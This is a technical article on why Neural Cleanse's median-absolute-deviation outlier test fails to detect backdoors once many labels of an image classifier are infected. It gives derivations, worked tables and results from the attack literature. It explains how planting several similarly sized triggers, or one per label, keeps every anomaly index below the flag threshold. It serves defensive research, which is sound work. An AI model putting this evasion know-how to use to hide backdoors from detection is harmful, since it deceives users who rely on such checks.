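# Why median-absolute-deviation scoring misses backdoors planted in many labels

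## How Neural Cleanse decides that a label is infected

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as ten digits or 43 traffic signs. A backdoor is a hidden rule trained into the network. The network labels ordinary pictures correctly but returns the attacker's chosen label when a picture contains a particular mark, called the trigger. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) described the threat to users who outsource a network's training or download a trained one. One of their examples is a classifier of US street signs that mistakes a stop sign for a speed-limit sign if there is a yellow Post-it note on it. When they photographed a real stop sign near their office with a note stuck on it, the classifier returned "speed limit" with 95% confidence.

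An accuracy test does not expose this kind of backdoor. Gu and colleagues built backdoored digit classifiers whose error rates on clean images were at most 0.17 percentage points higher than an honestly trained network's, and sometimes slightly lower. A user who tested such a model on a private set of clean images would therefore accept it. To find the backdoor, the user has to search for a trigger without knowing what it looks like or which label it makes the model output.

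*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) proposed a way to run that search. Researchers still use the method as a baseline. For example, *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) evaluates five backdoor defences, including Neural Cleanse with its original outlier test and threshold.

### The inequality behind the test

Neural Cleanse is designed for a defender who has the trained model, a set of correctly labelled clean images and some computing power. It does not need the poisoned training data or any example of the trigger.

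Wang and colleagues define a backdoor as a pattern that sends arbitrary inputs, whatever their true class, to one target label, which they call infected. An ordinary adversarial example, by contrast, is a change computed for one image that doesn't work on others. A trigger works on every image, so it acts as a shortcut, a small, fixed change that moves any image to the infected label. Moving every image to an uninfected label should take a much larger change, because it has to overwrite the features that made each image look like its own class.

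Write $\delta_{\forall\to t}$ for the smallest change that makes inputs of every class come out as label $t$, and $|T_t|$ for the size of the trigger planted for $t$. The whole test rests on this inequality:

$$\delta_{\forall\to t}\;\le\;|T_t|\;\ll\;\min_{i\neq t}\,\delta_{\forall\to i}$$

The left half follows from the definition of a backdoor, provided the trigger works on every class. Stamping the trigger on a picture sends it to $t$, so the smallest change that does this cannot be larger than the trigger. The right half is a claim about how attackers behave, so it does not follow from the definition. It contains two assumptions that can fail separately.

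Wang and colleagues argue that an attacker will keep the trigger small to escape notice, so $|T_t|$ will be far smaller than the change that any clean label requires.

The other assumption is that few labels are infected. The minimum on the right runs over all labels except $t$, so a second infected label with a trigger of similar size lowers that minimum and makes the inequality false, even though both labels are still abnormally easy to reach. Neural Cleanse says that one or more labels can be infected, "but we assume the majority of labels remain uninfected". It argues that an attacker who values stealth is unlikely to risk detection by planting many backdoors in one model. That reasoning is somewhat circular, since extra backdoors raise the risk of detection only if the detector can still detect them when there are many.

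### Reconstructing a trigger for every label

Nobody can compute $\delta_{\forall\to t}$ exactly, so Neural Cleanse approximates it by trigger inversion: it optimises a mask and a pattern until they send clean images to label $t$ with as little change as possible. The formula for applying a candidate trigger to an image $x$ is

$$x'_{i,j,c}=(1-m_{i,j})\,x_{i,j,c}+m_{i,j}\,\Delta_{i,j,c}$$

Here $i$ and $j$ give a pixel's position and $c$ its colour channel. The pattern $\Delta$ is a full image of colour values. The mask $m$ holds one number between 0 and 1 for each pixel position, shared by all colour channels. Where the mask is 1, the pattern replaces the original pixel. Where it is 0, the pixel is unchanged, and in between the two blend. Wang and colleagues had in mind real triggers whose masks use only 0 and 1, but they let the mask vary continuously because gradient descent requires differentiability.

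For each label $t$ the optimiser then solves

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\;\ell\big(t,\,f(x')\big)+\lambda\,\lVert m\rVert_1\qquad\text{over the clean images } x$$

where $f$ is the classifier under inspection. The first term is the cross-entropy loss, which falls as more of the altered images come out as $t$. The second is the L1 norm of the mask, the sum of its entries, which is roughly the number of pixels the trigger replaces. The weight $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between them. A small $\lambda$ gives triggers that work nearly always but may sprawl, and a large one gives compact triggers that may fail. Wang and colleagues adjust $\lambda$ during the run so that more than 99% of the clean images end up at the target label, and they report that detection is not sensitive to the exact figure.

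Because of this rule, the optimiser returns a working trigger for every label, infected or not. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) gives figures for classifiers adapted from CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text. Across four attacks, the trigger recovered for the backdoored class succeeded on 99.3% to 99.5% of images, and the success rates for the other classes were within about 0.6 percentage points of that. The defender therefore can't use the success rate to tell the classes apart and has only the size of the mask to go on. In the same experiments, the mask for the backdoored class was smaller than those of the other classes by roughly 13,000 to 20,000. But the clean model also had a class whose mask was about 7,500 smaller than the rest. A gap alone does not show a backdoor, so the defender needs a measure of how large a gap is normal.

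The procedure requires one optimisation per label, which is slow for classifiers with many labels. On a face-recognition model with 1,283 labels, it took 14.6 seconds per label and 5.2 hours in all. Wang and colleagues cut this to 1.3 hours by first running every label for a few iterations, then finishing the 100 with the smallest masks and another 100 chosen at random to estimate the normal spread. The infected label's score barely changed (3.92 against 3.91).

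### The anomaly index

At this point the defender has one number per label, the mask norm, which can be written $n_t=\lVert m_t\rVert_1$. Neural Cleanse takes the median of these norms, measures how far each norm lies from it, and takes the median of those distances. This second median is the median absolute deviation (MAD). The anomaly index of label $t$ is

$$\mathrm{AI}_t=\frac{\lvert\, n_t-\operatorname{med}(n)\,\rvert}{1.4826\times\operatorname{med}_i\,\lvert\, n_i-\operatorname{med}(n)\,\rvert}$$

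and the method flags label $t$ when $\mathrm{AI}_t>2$ and $n_t<\operatorname{med}(n)$. The second condition restricts the test to the low side. An unusually large mask means only that a label is hard to reach, which is no sign of a backdoor.

The constant 1.4826 converts the MAD into the units of a standard deviation, assuming the norms are normally distributed. An index of 2 then means two standard deviations from the centre, and about 5% of normally distributed values lie further out in either direction. Wang and colleagues say that a label beyond this point has a probability above 95% of being an outlier. That is a loose reading, because the 5% is how often a clean label would fall that far out, not the probability that a label that far out is clean. They also note that mask norms cannot be negative and are asymmetrically distributed, and cite later statistical work to support using the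 MAD on such data.

Suppose five labels have mask norms of 10, 50, 55, 60 and 70. The median is 55, the distances from it are 45, 5, 0, 5 and 15, and the median of those distances (the MAD) is 5. The denominator is 1.4826 × 5, or about 7.4. The label with norm 10 scores 45 / 7.4, about 6.1, and Neural Cleanse flags it. The label with norm 70 scores just over 2 but passes because its norm is above the median. The one very small norm barely affects the median or the MAD, which would both be the same if it were 40 instead of 10. Neural Cleanse uses medians instead of a mean and a standard deviation because they resist a stray value in this way, but that resistance weakens as the number of infected labels grows.

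The index also requires enough labels to define a normal spread. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, prove that it is uninformative with only two labels. The median of two norms is their midpoint, so both norms lie at the same distance from it, and that distance is also the MAD. The index is therefore always 1/1.4826, about 0.67, and Neural Cleanse passes every two-class model, backdoored or not.

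### Results with a single infected label

Wang and colleagues tested the method on six infected models, each with exactly one infected label, and on a clean counterpart of each. They trained four of the infected models themselves: a digit classifier (10 labels), a traffic-sign classifier (43) and two face recognisers (65 and 1,283). The trigger in these was a white square covering about 1% of the image. The other two, released with an earlier attack paper, were face recognisers with 2,622 labels and triggers covering 7% of the image.

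All six infected models had an anomaly index above 3, and all the clean models had one below 2. In every infected model, the infected label had a smaller mask norm than any uninfected label. Most of these runs used training images, but a repeat of the test with half of the held-out test images, described in an appendix, showed the same separation.

The recovered masks were also smaller than the planted triggers, which is consistent with the left half of the inequality. The recovered mask had a norm of 12.0 for the digit classifier and 14.7 for traffic signs, against 16 for the planted trigger in both. In the two released face models, the recovered masks were far smaller than the originals (311 against 3,481, and 574 against 3,598) and sat elsewhere in the image, because the optimiser had found a more compact way to trigger the same backdoor. This helps detection, since the test needs only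 a small mask, not the attacker's own pattern.

Neural Cleanse flagged the infected label in all six models, and in four of them it flagged nothing else. It also flagged 23 uninfected labels in the 1,283-label face model and one in one of the released models. Wang and colleagues think these labels really are easier to reach and consider the extra flags a useful warning. The normal distribution seems a poor guide to how often false flags occur by chance. It would place about 29 of 1,283 clean labels beyond the threshold on the low side, but the clean version of the same face model had none there.

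Six infected models are also too few to give a detection rate. Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023), in *UMD*, provide a larger check, with 20 single-target models on each of three image datasets:

| Dataset | Infected models flagged | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes of objects and animals) | 55% | 40% |
| GTSRB (43 traffic signs) | 85% | 10% |
| Imagenette (10 classes, larger photographs) | 85% | 10% |

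Half of the infected models had a large perturbation as their trigger instead of a compact patch. The mask formula was not designed for large perturbations, so the middle column may understate performance on patches. This does not explain the false alarms, which come from models with no trigger.

Network depth also seems to affect detection. Qiu and colleagues planted a backdoor triggered by a single patch covering 3.5% of the image in four large architectures, on two datasets, and compared each model with a clean counterpart. Neural Cleanse classified both models correctly in one of the eight pairs. It flagged both models in two pairs and neither in the other five. Qiu and colleagues suspect that deeper networks make the trigger harder to reconstruct, but the evidence is weak because they tested only one pair for each combination of architecture and dataset.

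The more recent *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (2025) also reports that, with one target class, the infected label's norm was clearly the lowest and Neural Cleanse identified it. The method therefore works in the case it was designed for, but its error rate depends a good deal on the dataset and the network.

### Attacks with one target and with many

All of these results concern the all-to-one attack, in which one trigger sends inputs of every class to a single label. Other arrangements differ in the number of triggers and in which classes each trigger affects. The table shows each arrangement for a classifier with the labels stop, yield and speed limit.

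| Attack | Example | Infected labels |
|---|---|---|
| All-to-one | A yellow sticker turns every sign into "speed limit" | 1 of 3 |
| N-to-N | A yellow sticker turns every sign into "speed limit"; a blue one turns every sign into "stop" | 2 of 3 |
| All-to-all | A yellow sticker turns stop into yield, yield into speed limit, and speed limit into stop | 3 of 3 |
| X2X | A yellow sticker turns stop into yield and yield into speed limit, and leaves speed-limit signs alone | 2 of 3 |

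The name N-to-N comes from *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022), where each of N triggers targets a different class. An N-to-N attack is in effect several all-to-one attacks in the same model. For each infected label, one small change still sends inputs from any class to that label, so the left half of the inequality holds and only the comparison with other labels is in doubt.

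Gu and colleagues introduced the all-to-all attack by training a digit classifier to classify a triggered digit $i$ as $i+1$. The classifier assigned the intended wrong label to more than 99% of triggered images. Every label is infected, but the trigger sends only one source class, rather than all inputs, to each label, so its size no longer sets an upper limit on $\delta_{\forall\to t}$.

Xiang and colleagues use X2X as a general term for attacks with one trigger. They describe such an attack as a set of (source, target) pairs. The source and target in a pair must differ, and no source class may appear in two pairs, because a single trigger cannot send the same class to two labels. All-to-one and all-to-all attacks are special cases of X2X, but N-to-N attacks are not, because they send the same class to different labels depending on the trigger.

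Papers differ in what they call a "single-target" attack. *M-to-N Backdoor Paradigm* (2022), for example, applies the term to the $i$ to $i+1$ mapping because each source class has only one target, even though every label in the model is infected.

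## What several small triggers do to the median and the MAD

In an N-to-N attack, every infected label still has an abnormally small mask norm, but comparing the labels can fail to expose them. Neural Cleanse computes the median and the MAD from all labels because the clean ones are not known in advance, so each infected label shifts the standard used to judge every label.

Statisticians use the term masking for when several outliers distort the reference distribution so that none of them stands out. The problem is much older than backdoors. Wang and colleagues chose the MAD for its resilience to multiple outliers, citing a 1974 paper by the statistician Frank Hampel. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024), which includes a short history of masking, credits Hampel with warning, also in 1974, that masking can make identifying several outliers laborious and error-prone.

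### Why the MAD has a 50% breakdown point

A single outlier can inflate the mean and standard deviation enough to escape a test that uses them. Rousseeuw and Hubert (2017), in *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics*, give the example of five length measurements: 6.27, 6.34, 6.25, 6.31 and 6.28. If someone records the fourth as 63.1, the mean rises from 6.29 to 17.65 and the standard deviation from 0.035 to 25.41. The wrong value is then only 1.79 standard deviations from the mean, so a rule that flags values beyond 2.5 misses it. Using the median and the MAD instead gives the same value a score of 1,277.5.

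The breakdown point measures this kind of resistance. It is the smallest share of the data that someone must replace to move an estimate arbitrarily far. Replacing one value is enough to do this to the mean, so the mean's breakdown point approaches 0% as the data set grows. The median and the MAD each have a breakdown point of about 50%.

*Robust Statistics* (Rousseeuw, 2019) uses a counting argument to show how many arbitrary values the median can withstand. In a traffic-sign classifier with 43 labels, the median is the 22nd smallest norm. If 21 labels are infected, the median still lies between the smallest and largest clean norms, whatever the infected norms are, because 21 norms cannot fill the 22 places at or below the median, or the 22 at or above it. With 22 infected labels, the median can be an infected norm outside that range.

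The MAD is a median of distances, so similar counting applies. But a measure of spread can fail either by exploding, which makes every outlier look ordinary, or by imploding towards zero, which makes ordinary values look extreme because the score divides by it. With 43 labels, replacing 21 norms is enough to reduce the MAD to zero if the replacements all equal one of the remaining norms.

Rousseeuw gives 50% as the highest possible breakdown point for any estimate of centre or spread that follows the data when all values shift or rescale together. If more than half of the values are outliers, such an estimator cannot tell which group is the regular one. The breakdown point can easily be lower. *A Robust Moment System Based on Absolute Deviations and Quantile Slicing* (2026) derives a value of 1/(2b) for statistics that cut the data into b slices and take a median in each, since each median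 depends on fewer values. A defender who compared labels only within small groups would lose resistance to outliers in the same way.

Wang and colleagues assume that the majority of labels are uninfected, which matches the breakdown point almost exactly but is too weak for their purpose. It guarantees that the median stays within the range of the clean norms, but the median may lie anywhere in that range, and the MAD may be several times larger than it would be without the infected labels. Detection depends on the size of these errors well before breakdown. Croux and Haesbroeck make the general point in *Maxbias Curves of Robust Location Estimators based on Subranges* that two estimators with the same breakdown point can respond quite differently to a given amount of contamination.

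### A worked example with ten labels

The norms in this table are invented. Each row describes a classifier with ten labels, and the infected labels all have much smaller norms than the clean labels.

| Infected norms | Clean norms | Median | MAD | Index of the lowest norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 60, 70, 75, 80, 85, 90, 95, 100, 110 | 82.5 | 12.5 | 3.64 |
| 15, 18, 20 | 70, 80, 85, 90, 95, 100, 110 | 82.5 | 15 | 3.04 |
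| 15, 18, 20, 22 | 70, 80, 90, 95, 100, 110 | 75 | 30 | 1.35 |
| 15, 18, 20, 22, 24 | 70, 80, 90, 100, 110 | 47 | 30.5 | 0.71 |
| 15, 18, 20, 22, 24, 26 | 80, 90, 100, 110 | 25 | 8.5 | 0.79 |

The test works as intended with one infected label. It still flags all three when there are three, at indices of 2.81, 2.90 and 3.04. It flags none when there are four, and the highest index is 1.35. The four infected labels are no harder to separate from the clean ones by eye, since the largest infected norm is 22 and the smallest clean norm is 70.

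In the row with four infected labels, the median is 75, whereas the median of the six clean norms alone would be 92.5. The median of ten values lies halfway between the fifth and sixth smallest. The infected labels have the four smallest norms, so the fifth and sixth are the two smallest clean norms, 70 and 80.

The MAD has grown as well. It is the average of the fifth and sixth smallest distances from the median. The six clean labels are at distances 5, 5, 15, 20, 25 and 35, and all the infected ones are further away, so the MAD is 30, almost as large as the distance to the furthest clean label. With a single infected label, the fifth and sixth smallest distances belonged to labels in the middle of a group of nine clean labels.

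When half the labels are infected, the median falls in the gap between the infected and clean groups. Every label is then about one MAD from the median, so every index is close to 0.67, the same score that both labels get in any two-class model.

With six infected labels, the median is an infected norm, and the MAD of 8.5 measures how much the infected norms differ from each other. The four clean labels have anomaly indices between 4.4 and 6.7. Rousseeuw and Hubert call this swamping, where good data points appear to be outliers. Neural Cleanse discards these scores because it considers only norms below the median, and the model passes.

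Whether the test catches the infected labels depends on how far their norms are from the clean norms, relative to the spread of the clean norms, as well as on how many labels are infected. If the four infected norms stay the same but the clean norms are 85, 88, 90, 92, 95 and 98, the median is 86.5 and the MAD is 10. The infected labels then score between 4.4 and 4.8, and the test flags all four.

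### How small an infected norm has to be

We can calculate that dependence exactly if the clean norms are normally distributed. Let $\mu$ be their mean and $\sigma$ their standard deviation, and let a share $\varepsilon$ of all labels be infected, with norms well below the clean ones. We also assume that the number of labels is large enough to use shares in place of counts.

Half of all labels lie below the median. The infected labels supply a share $\varepsilon$ of that half, so clean labels need to supply only $\tfrac12-\varepsilon$. Clean labels make up $1-\varepsilon$ of the total, which means that the median of all labels sits at the following quantile of the clean norms:

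$$q=\frac{\tfrac12-\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}$$

With no infected labels this is the 50th percentile. With 30% infected it is 0.2/0.7, or about the 29th percentile. For normal norms the median is therefore $\mu-b\sigma$, where

$$b=\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1}{2-2\varepsilon}\right)$$

and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Rousseeuw gives the same expression as the largest error that a share $\varepsilon$ of outliers can cause in the median of normal data. Croux and Haesbroeck prove a more general version for a family of estimators related to the median, and show that the worst case places all the contamination on one side, infinitely far away.

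The median depends only on how many values lie on each side of it, so a mask norm of 20 lowers it as much as a norm of minus infinity would. Several small triggers therefore produce the worst case for the median without any special effort by the attacker. Rousseeuw notes that the median has the smallest maximum error of all estimators of the centre that shift with the data, though others may do better against this particular pattern.

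The MAD is the distance from the median within which half of all labels lie. Write it as $s\sigma$. If the infected labels are further away than this, only clean labels fall within the distance, so

$$(1-\varepsilon)\big[\Phi(s-b)-\Phi(-s-b)\big]=\tfrac12$$

The clean labels within reach must make up $1/(2-2\varepsilon)$ of the clean group. This is 50% when nothing is infected and 71% when 30% of labels are. The interval is also centred on a point below the clean mean, where clean norms are sparser, and has to be wider for that reason too. (If an infected norm lies nearer to the median than the MAD, its index is below 0.67 and it passes anyway.)

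Now take an infected label whose norm is $k$ standard deviations below the clean mean. Its distance from the median is $(k-b)\sigma$, and Neural Cleanse flags it when

$$\frac{k-b}{1.4826\,s}>2,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad k>b+2.965\,s$$

The equation for $s$ has no simple closed solution, but solving it numerically gives these values:

| Share of labels infected | Fall of the median, $b$ | MAD, $s$ | Distance below the clean mean needed for an index of 2, $k$ | Clean spread $\sigma/\mu$ above which even a norm of zero passes |
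|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0% | 0.00 | 0.67 | 2.0 | 50% |
| 10% | 0.14 | 0.77 | 2.4 | 41% |
| 18.6% | 0.29 | 0.90 | 3.0 | 34% |
| 30% | 0.57 | 1.24 | 4.2 | 24% |
| 40% | 0.97 | 1.94 | 6.7 | 15% |
| 45% | 1.34 | 2.67 | 9.3 | 11% |

The second, third and fourth columns are in standard deviations of the clean norms. All three grow without limit as the share approaches 50%, the breakdown point.

The larger MAD causes most of the increase in the required distance. When 30% of labels are infected, that distance has risen by 2.2 standard deviations, with about 1.6 due to the larger MAD and 0.6 to the lower median.

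Wang and colleagues found that detection on traffic signs became very difficult beyond 8 infected labels out of 43, or 18.6%. At that share, an infected label must lie 1.5 times as far below the clean mean to be flagged as it would if it were the only one. Whether this hides it depends on how far the planted triggers' norms were from the clean norms, so the calculation gives no fixed percentage at which the test stops working.

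This suggests that detection will often fail suddenly as more labels are infected. If an attacker plants triggers of similar size, the infected norms lie close together and cross the threshold at about the same time. In the invented example, increasing the number of infected labels from three to four reduced the number flagged from three to zero.

### The limit at a norm of zero

An attacker who plants many triggers might be expected to pay for it by having to avoid very small ones, since a smaller norm always gives a higher index when the median and the MAD stay the same. But a norm cannot fall below zero, so no label can be further below the median than the median itself. This gives a ceiling on the index of any label that the test can flag:

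$$\mathrm{AI}_t\;\le\;\frac{\operatorname{med}(n)}{1.4826\times\mathrm{MAD}}$$

When the MAD exceeds about 34% of the median, the ceiling on a small trigger's anomaly index is below 2, so Neural Cleanse cannot flag any label, however small its trigger. This holds for any distribution of the norms and any number of labels.

In the invented example with four infected labels, the median is 75 and the MAD is 30, or 40% of the median. Even a label that needed no trigger, with a norm of zero, would score only 1.69 and pass. With three infected labels, the MAD is 18% of the median and the highest score a small trigger can get is 3.71, so small triggers can still be detected.

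If the clean norms are normally distributed, the same limit follows from the required distance $k$. A norm of zero is $\mu/\sigma$ standard deviations below the clean mean, so the test can flag it only if $\mu/\sigma$ is greater than $k$. The last column of the table gives this limit as a relative spread, the standard deviation divided by the mean. If 40% of labels are infected, the test misses every trigger when the relative spread is above 15%. The six clean norms in the example have a mean of about 91, a standard deviation of about 14, and a relative spread of 16%, just above the limit.

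The 50% in the top row is approximate because a normal distribution with that much spread puts about 2% of its values below zero, and norms cannot be negative. The ceiling does not have this problem, and a defender can compute it from the norms already measured. If the ceiling is below 2, the test could not have flagged anything, so a defender learns nothing from the lack of flags.

### Skewed norms

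Wang and colleagues acknowledge that mask norms are asymmetrically distributed but do not say which way they skew. The formula for $q$ holds for any distribution, so 30% of infected labels always move the median to about the 29th percentile of the clean norms. The distance the median moves and the amount the MAD grows depend on the shape of the distribution.

A long tail of large norms changes the zero-norm limit very little. Suppose the clean norms are lognormal (their logarithms are normally distributed), so that all are positive and a few are very large. The relative spread above which every trigger passes is then 55% for a single infected label, 25% when 30% of labels are infected and 15% when 40% are, compared with 50%, 24% and 15% for normally distributed norms.

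The effect on false alarms is greater. Rousseeuw and Hubert warn that a symmetric rule, such as the usual boxplot, flags many regular points when the data are skewed, and they describe a version that adjusts each side for the skew. The direction of the skew matters for Neural Cleanse because it flags only unusually low norms, and lognormal norms have a short lower tail. With a relative spread of 40%, we would expect the test to flag fewer than one of 1,283 clean labels if the norms are lognormal, compared with about 29 if they are normally distributed. This would fit the lack of false flags in the clean face-recognition model, although Wang and colleagues do not describe the distribution of its norms in enough detail to check.

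A long tail of small norms has the opposite effect. If clean norms cluster near a maximum and become exponentially rarer below it, the test flags about 12% of the labels in a model with no backdoor. The defender therefore can't infer a false-alarm rate from an index of 2, as they could if the norms were normally distributed.

### Few classes

The derivation assumes a large number of labels. In a ten-class model, each additional infected label raises the infected share by ten percentage points, and the median and the MAD each depend on one or two values in the middle of a short list. Small differences between clean norms can then determine whether infected labels are flagged, as in the two versions of the example with four infected labels.

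The MAD is also an imprecise estimate when there are few values. Rousseeuw gives its efficiency on normal data as 37%, so in large samples it needs about 2.7 times as many values as the standard deviation to reach the same precision. A MAD that is too small by chance raises every index and causes false alarms, while one that is too large hides infected labels. Even without this noise, if each of ten clean labels independently had a 2.3% chance of being falsely flagged, about 21% of clean models would have at least one false flag. Xiang and colleagues measured rates of 40% on CIFAR-10 and 10% on Imagenette for ten-class models.

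If one of three labels is infected and its norm is far below the others, the median is the smaller clean norm. The MAD, the test's only measure of normal spread, is the gap between the two clean norms. The test flags the infected label only if its norm is more than 2.97 times that gap below the median.

If two of three labels are infected and their norms are closer to each other than to the clean label's norm, the median is the larger infected norm and the MAD is the difference between the two infected norms. The label with the lowest norm then has an index of 0.67, whatever the size of its trigger. In a three-label classifier where yellow and blue stickers turn signs into "speed limit" and "stop", both backdoors would always go undetected if their recovered masks were of similar size.

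### When every label is infected

An attacker can also plant a separate trigger for every label. The median and the MAD then describe only infected labels, with no clean label for comparison.

The anomaly index does not change if every norm is multiplied by the same number, because its numerator and denominator are both multiplied by that number. Suppose a clean model has the invented norms 60, 65, 70, 75, 80, 85, 90, 95, 100 and 110. Its lowest label has an index of 1.21. Dividing every norm by five gives 12, 13, 14, 15, 16, 17, 18, 19, 20 and 22, which might be the norms of a model with a small trigger planted in each label. The lowest label's index is still 1.21, so the test classifies both models the same way.

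The norms still contain enough information to identify the backdoored labels, because 12 to 22 pixels is very little if clean labels normally require 60 to 110. Neural Cleanse loses this information when it divides by the model's own MAD. To use it, a defender needs some idea of what clean norms look like for that kind of task and network, for instance from other models known to be clean. That requires more than the single model and the clean images that Neural Cleanse uses.

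## Separate triggers planted in many labels

Wang and colleagues tested their own defence, Neural Cleanse, against N-to-N attacks. They planted a growing number of backdoors in each of four classifiers, trained on digits, traffic signs and two face datasets, and gave every trigger its own colour pattern.

### How many infected labels the test tolerates

For the traffic-sign classifier they infected between 1 and 13 of the 43 labels and averaged the anomaly index over ten rounds. Detection became very difficult beyond 8 infected labels. The other classifiers had different limits:

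| Task | Labels | Most infected labels detected | Share | Distance below the clean mean needed at that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 10 | 3 | 30% | 4.2 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 43 | 8 | 18.6% | 3.0 |
| Faces (PubFig) | 65 | 24 | 36.9% | 5.7 |
| Faces (YouTube Face) | 1,283 | 375 | 29.2% | 4.1 |

The values in the last column come from the earlier formula for normally distributed norms, not from measurements, and are in standard deviations of the clean norms. Wang and colleagues plot one index per model, so the limits seem to mark where the model as a whole stops scoring above 2. Near the limit, the test may already miss some of the infected labels.

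The number of labels does not explain the order of these limits. In a separate experiment on trigger size, Wang and colleagues argue that clean norms grow with the number of labels, which makes a given trigger easier to detect. But the model with 1,283 labels tolerated a smaller share of infected labels than the one with 65. Larger clean norms help only if the gap between infected and clean norms grows faster than the spread of the clean norms.

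The gap between the clean and infected norms, relative to the spread of the clean norms, accounts for the differences. For the PubFig model to score above 2 with 24 infected labels, its lowest infected norm had to lie about 5.7 standard deviations below the clean mean. Norms cannot be negative, so the standard deviation of its clean norms was at most about 17% of their mean. The limit for traffic signs corresponds to only about 3 standard deviations. Either the traffic-sign model's clean norms varied more, or its infected norms were closer to the clean ones.

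The tests with a single white square suggest that the norms of the infected labels were part of the reason. In the PubFig model, the optimiser recovered a mask with a norm of 171, which is 70% smaller than the planted trigger's norm of 576. For traffic signs, the reduction was only 8%. If the same held for the coloured triggers, the infected labels in the PubFig model had unusually small norms for the size of their triggers.

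The YouTube Face model allows a rough check of the calculation. When one label was infected, that label's index was 3.91. With so few infected labels, the index is the label's distance below the clean mean in standard deviations. The formula predicts that a label at that distance escapes detection once about 28% of labels are infected, and the measured limit was 29.2%. Some of this agreement may be luck, because the 3.91 was measured with a white square trigger instead of coloured ones and the formula assumes normally distributed norms.

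The limit of three infected labels for digits is the least precise, because a fourth raises the infected share from 30% to 40% and the required distance from 4.2 to 6.7 standard deviations. Any distance between those two values would produce the same limit.

### Trigger inversion still worked

Even when the anomaly index failed, the optimiser recovered the correct trigger for every infected label. Wang and colleagues plotted the norms from one round of the traffic-sign experiment, with up to 13 labels infected, and every infected label had a smaller norm than every uninfected one. The recovered triggers also looked similar to the planted ones, so only the scoring failed here.

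If a defender had sorted those norms, all the infected labels would have been at the bottom of the list. But the order alone does not show where the infected labels end, or whether there are any, because sorting a clean model's norms also puts some labels at the bottom.

### Inspecting or unlearning every trigger

Wang and colleagues offer two alternatives to the anomaly index. A cautious defender can judge by eye whether the recovered triggers are suspicious, or assume that every label is infected and remove every recovered trigger from the model.

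A reviewer can quickly look through 43 recovered triggers, but not 1,283. The reviewer also has to know what a planted trigger looks like once the optimiser has recovered it. Someone looking for a neat sticker could have judged the triggers recovered from the two released face models harmless, because they did not resemble the originals.

The removal method is called unlearning. The defender takes a clean sample one tenth the size of the training set, stamps the recovered trigger on a fifth of the images, keeps their correct labels and trains the model on the sample once. The model learns to give the right answer when the trigger is present. These are the results for the traffic-sign model with one infected label:

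| Treatment | Attack success rate | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.40% | 96.51% |
| Training on the sample with the recovered trigger | 0.14% | 92.91% |
| Training on clean images only | 95.69% | 92.02% |

Extra training on clean images alone barely weakened the backdoor, so the recovered trigger is what removes it. Accuracy fell by about four percentage points, and the extra training itself seems to be the cause, because the drop was slightly larger without the trigger.

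Wang and colleagues then infected all 43 labels and unlearned all 43 recovered triggers, which cut the average attack success rate to 2.83%. This is better evidence for trigger inversion than the plot of the norms, because no label was clean and the recovered triggers had to resemble the planted ones closely enough for the model to unlearn them. The paper reports similar benefits for the other classifiers. It also describes a filter that rejects images activating the same neurons as a recovered trigger. When set to reject 5% of clean images, the filter missed few triggered ones.

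The main drawback is computing time. A defender who wants to unlearn every trigger has to complete the optimisation for every label, without the shortcut that saved about three quarters of the time on the 1,283-label face model. For the most complex models in the 2019 experiments, a full run could take up to 17 days. Unlearning itself takes one to two orders of magnitude less computation than training a new model.

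The effect on accuracy is less certain. Wang and colleagues give no accuracy figure alongside the 2.83%. When they unlearned the triggers of labels that the test had flagged by mistake, 23 of them in one face model, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. This suggests that treating a clean label as infected does little harm, but they treated far fewer than all the labels.

An attacker can also plant several triggers for the same label. Wang and colleagues used nine white squares in different positions, each of which made the model predict the same traffic sign. One round of detection and unlearning found and removed only one of the nine backdoors, but three rounds brought the success rate of all nine below 5%. If every label had several triggers, the defender would have to repeat the full set of optimisations in each round and would have no working anomaly index for deciding when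 to stop.

Unlearning everything makes the model safer, but the defender still does not learn whether the supplier had planted a backdoor in it.

### Scores for later attacks

Both replies depend on trigger inversion, which did not always work against later attacks that used other kinds of trigger. Li, Xue and colleagues (2019), in *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization*, infected every label of a traffic-sign classifier with triggers that are hard for people to see. Tang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for Trojan Attack in Deep Neural Networks*, also infected every label, using an attack called TrojanNet. *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* infected three of ten labels.

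| Source | Dataset | Infected labels | Highest anomaly index | Labels flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | GTSRB | 43 of 43 | 1.22 to 1.80, depending on the type of trigger | None |
| Tang and colleagues | GTSRB | 43 of 43 | Below 2, close to the clean model's | None |
| *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack* | CIFAR-10 | 3 of 10 | 1.65 | None |
| *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack* | Ten classes of TinyImageNet (small photographs) | 3 of 10 | Above 2 | Two infected, one clean |

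When a backdoored model has an index below 2, either trigger inversion or the outlier test may have failed. If inversion worked, the infected labels still have small norms, and a better statistic could find them. If it failed, their norms look like those of clean labels, and no statistic computed from the norms can separate them. The best way to tell which step failed is to plant the same kind of trigger in a single label. Masking cannot occur with only one infected label, so if the index is still below 2, inversion probably failed.

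Li and colleagues ran this comparison for three of their four types of trigger. When the trigger sent every class to one label, Neural Cleanse flagged the right label in all three runs, but also flagged a clean label in two of them. When each of the 43 labels had its own trigger, it flagged nothing. The dataset and the network were the same, so the scoring probably caused the failure, as Li and colleagues argue.

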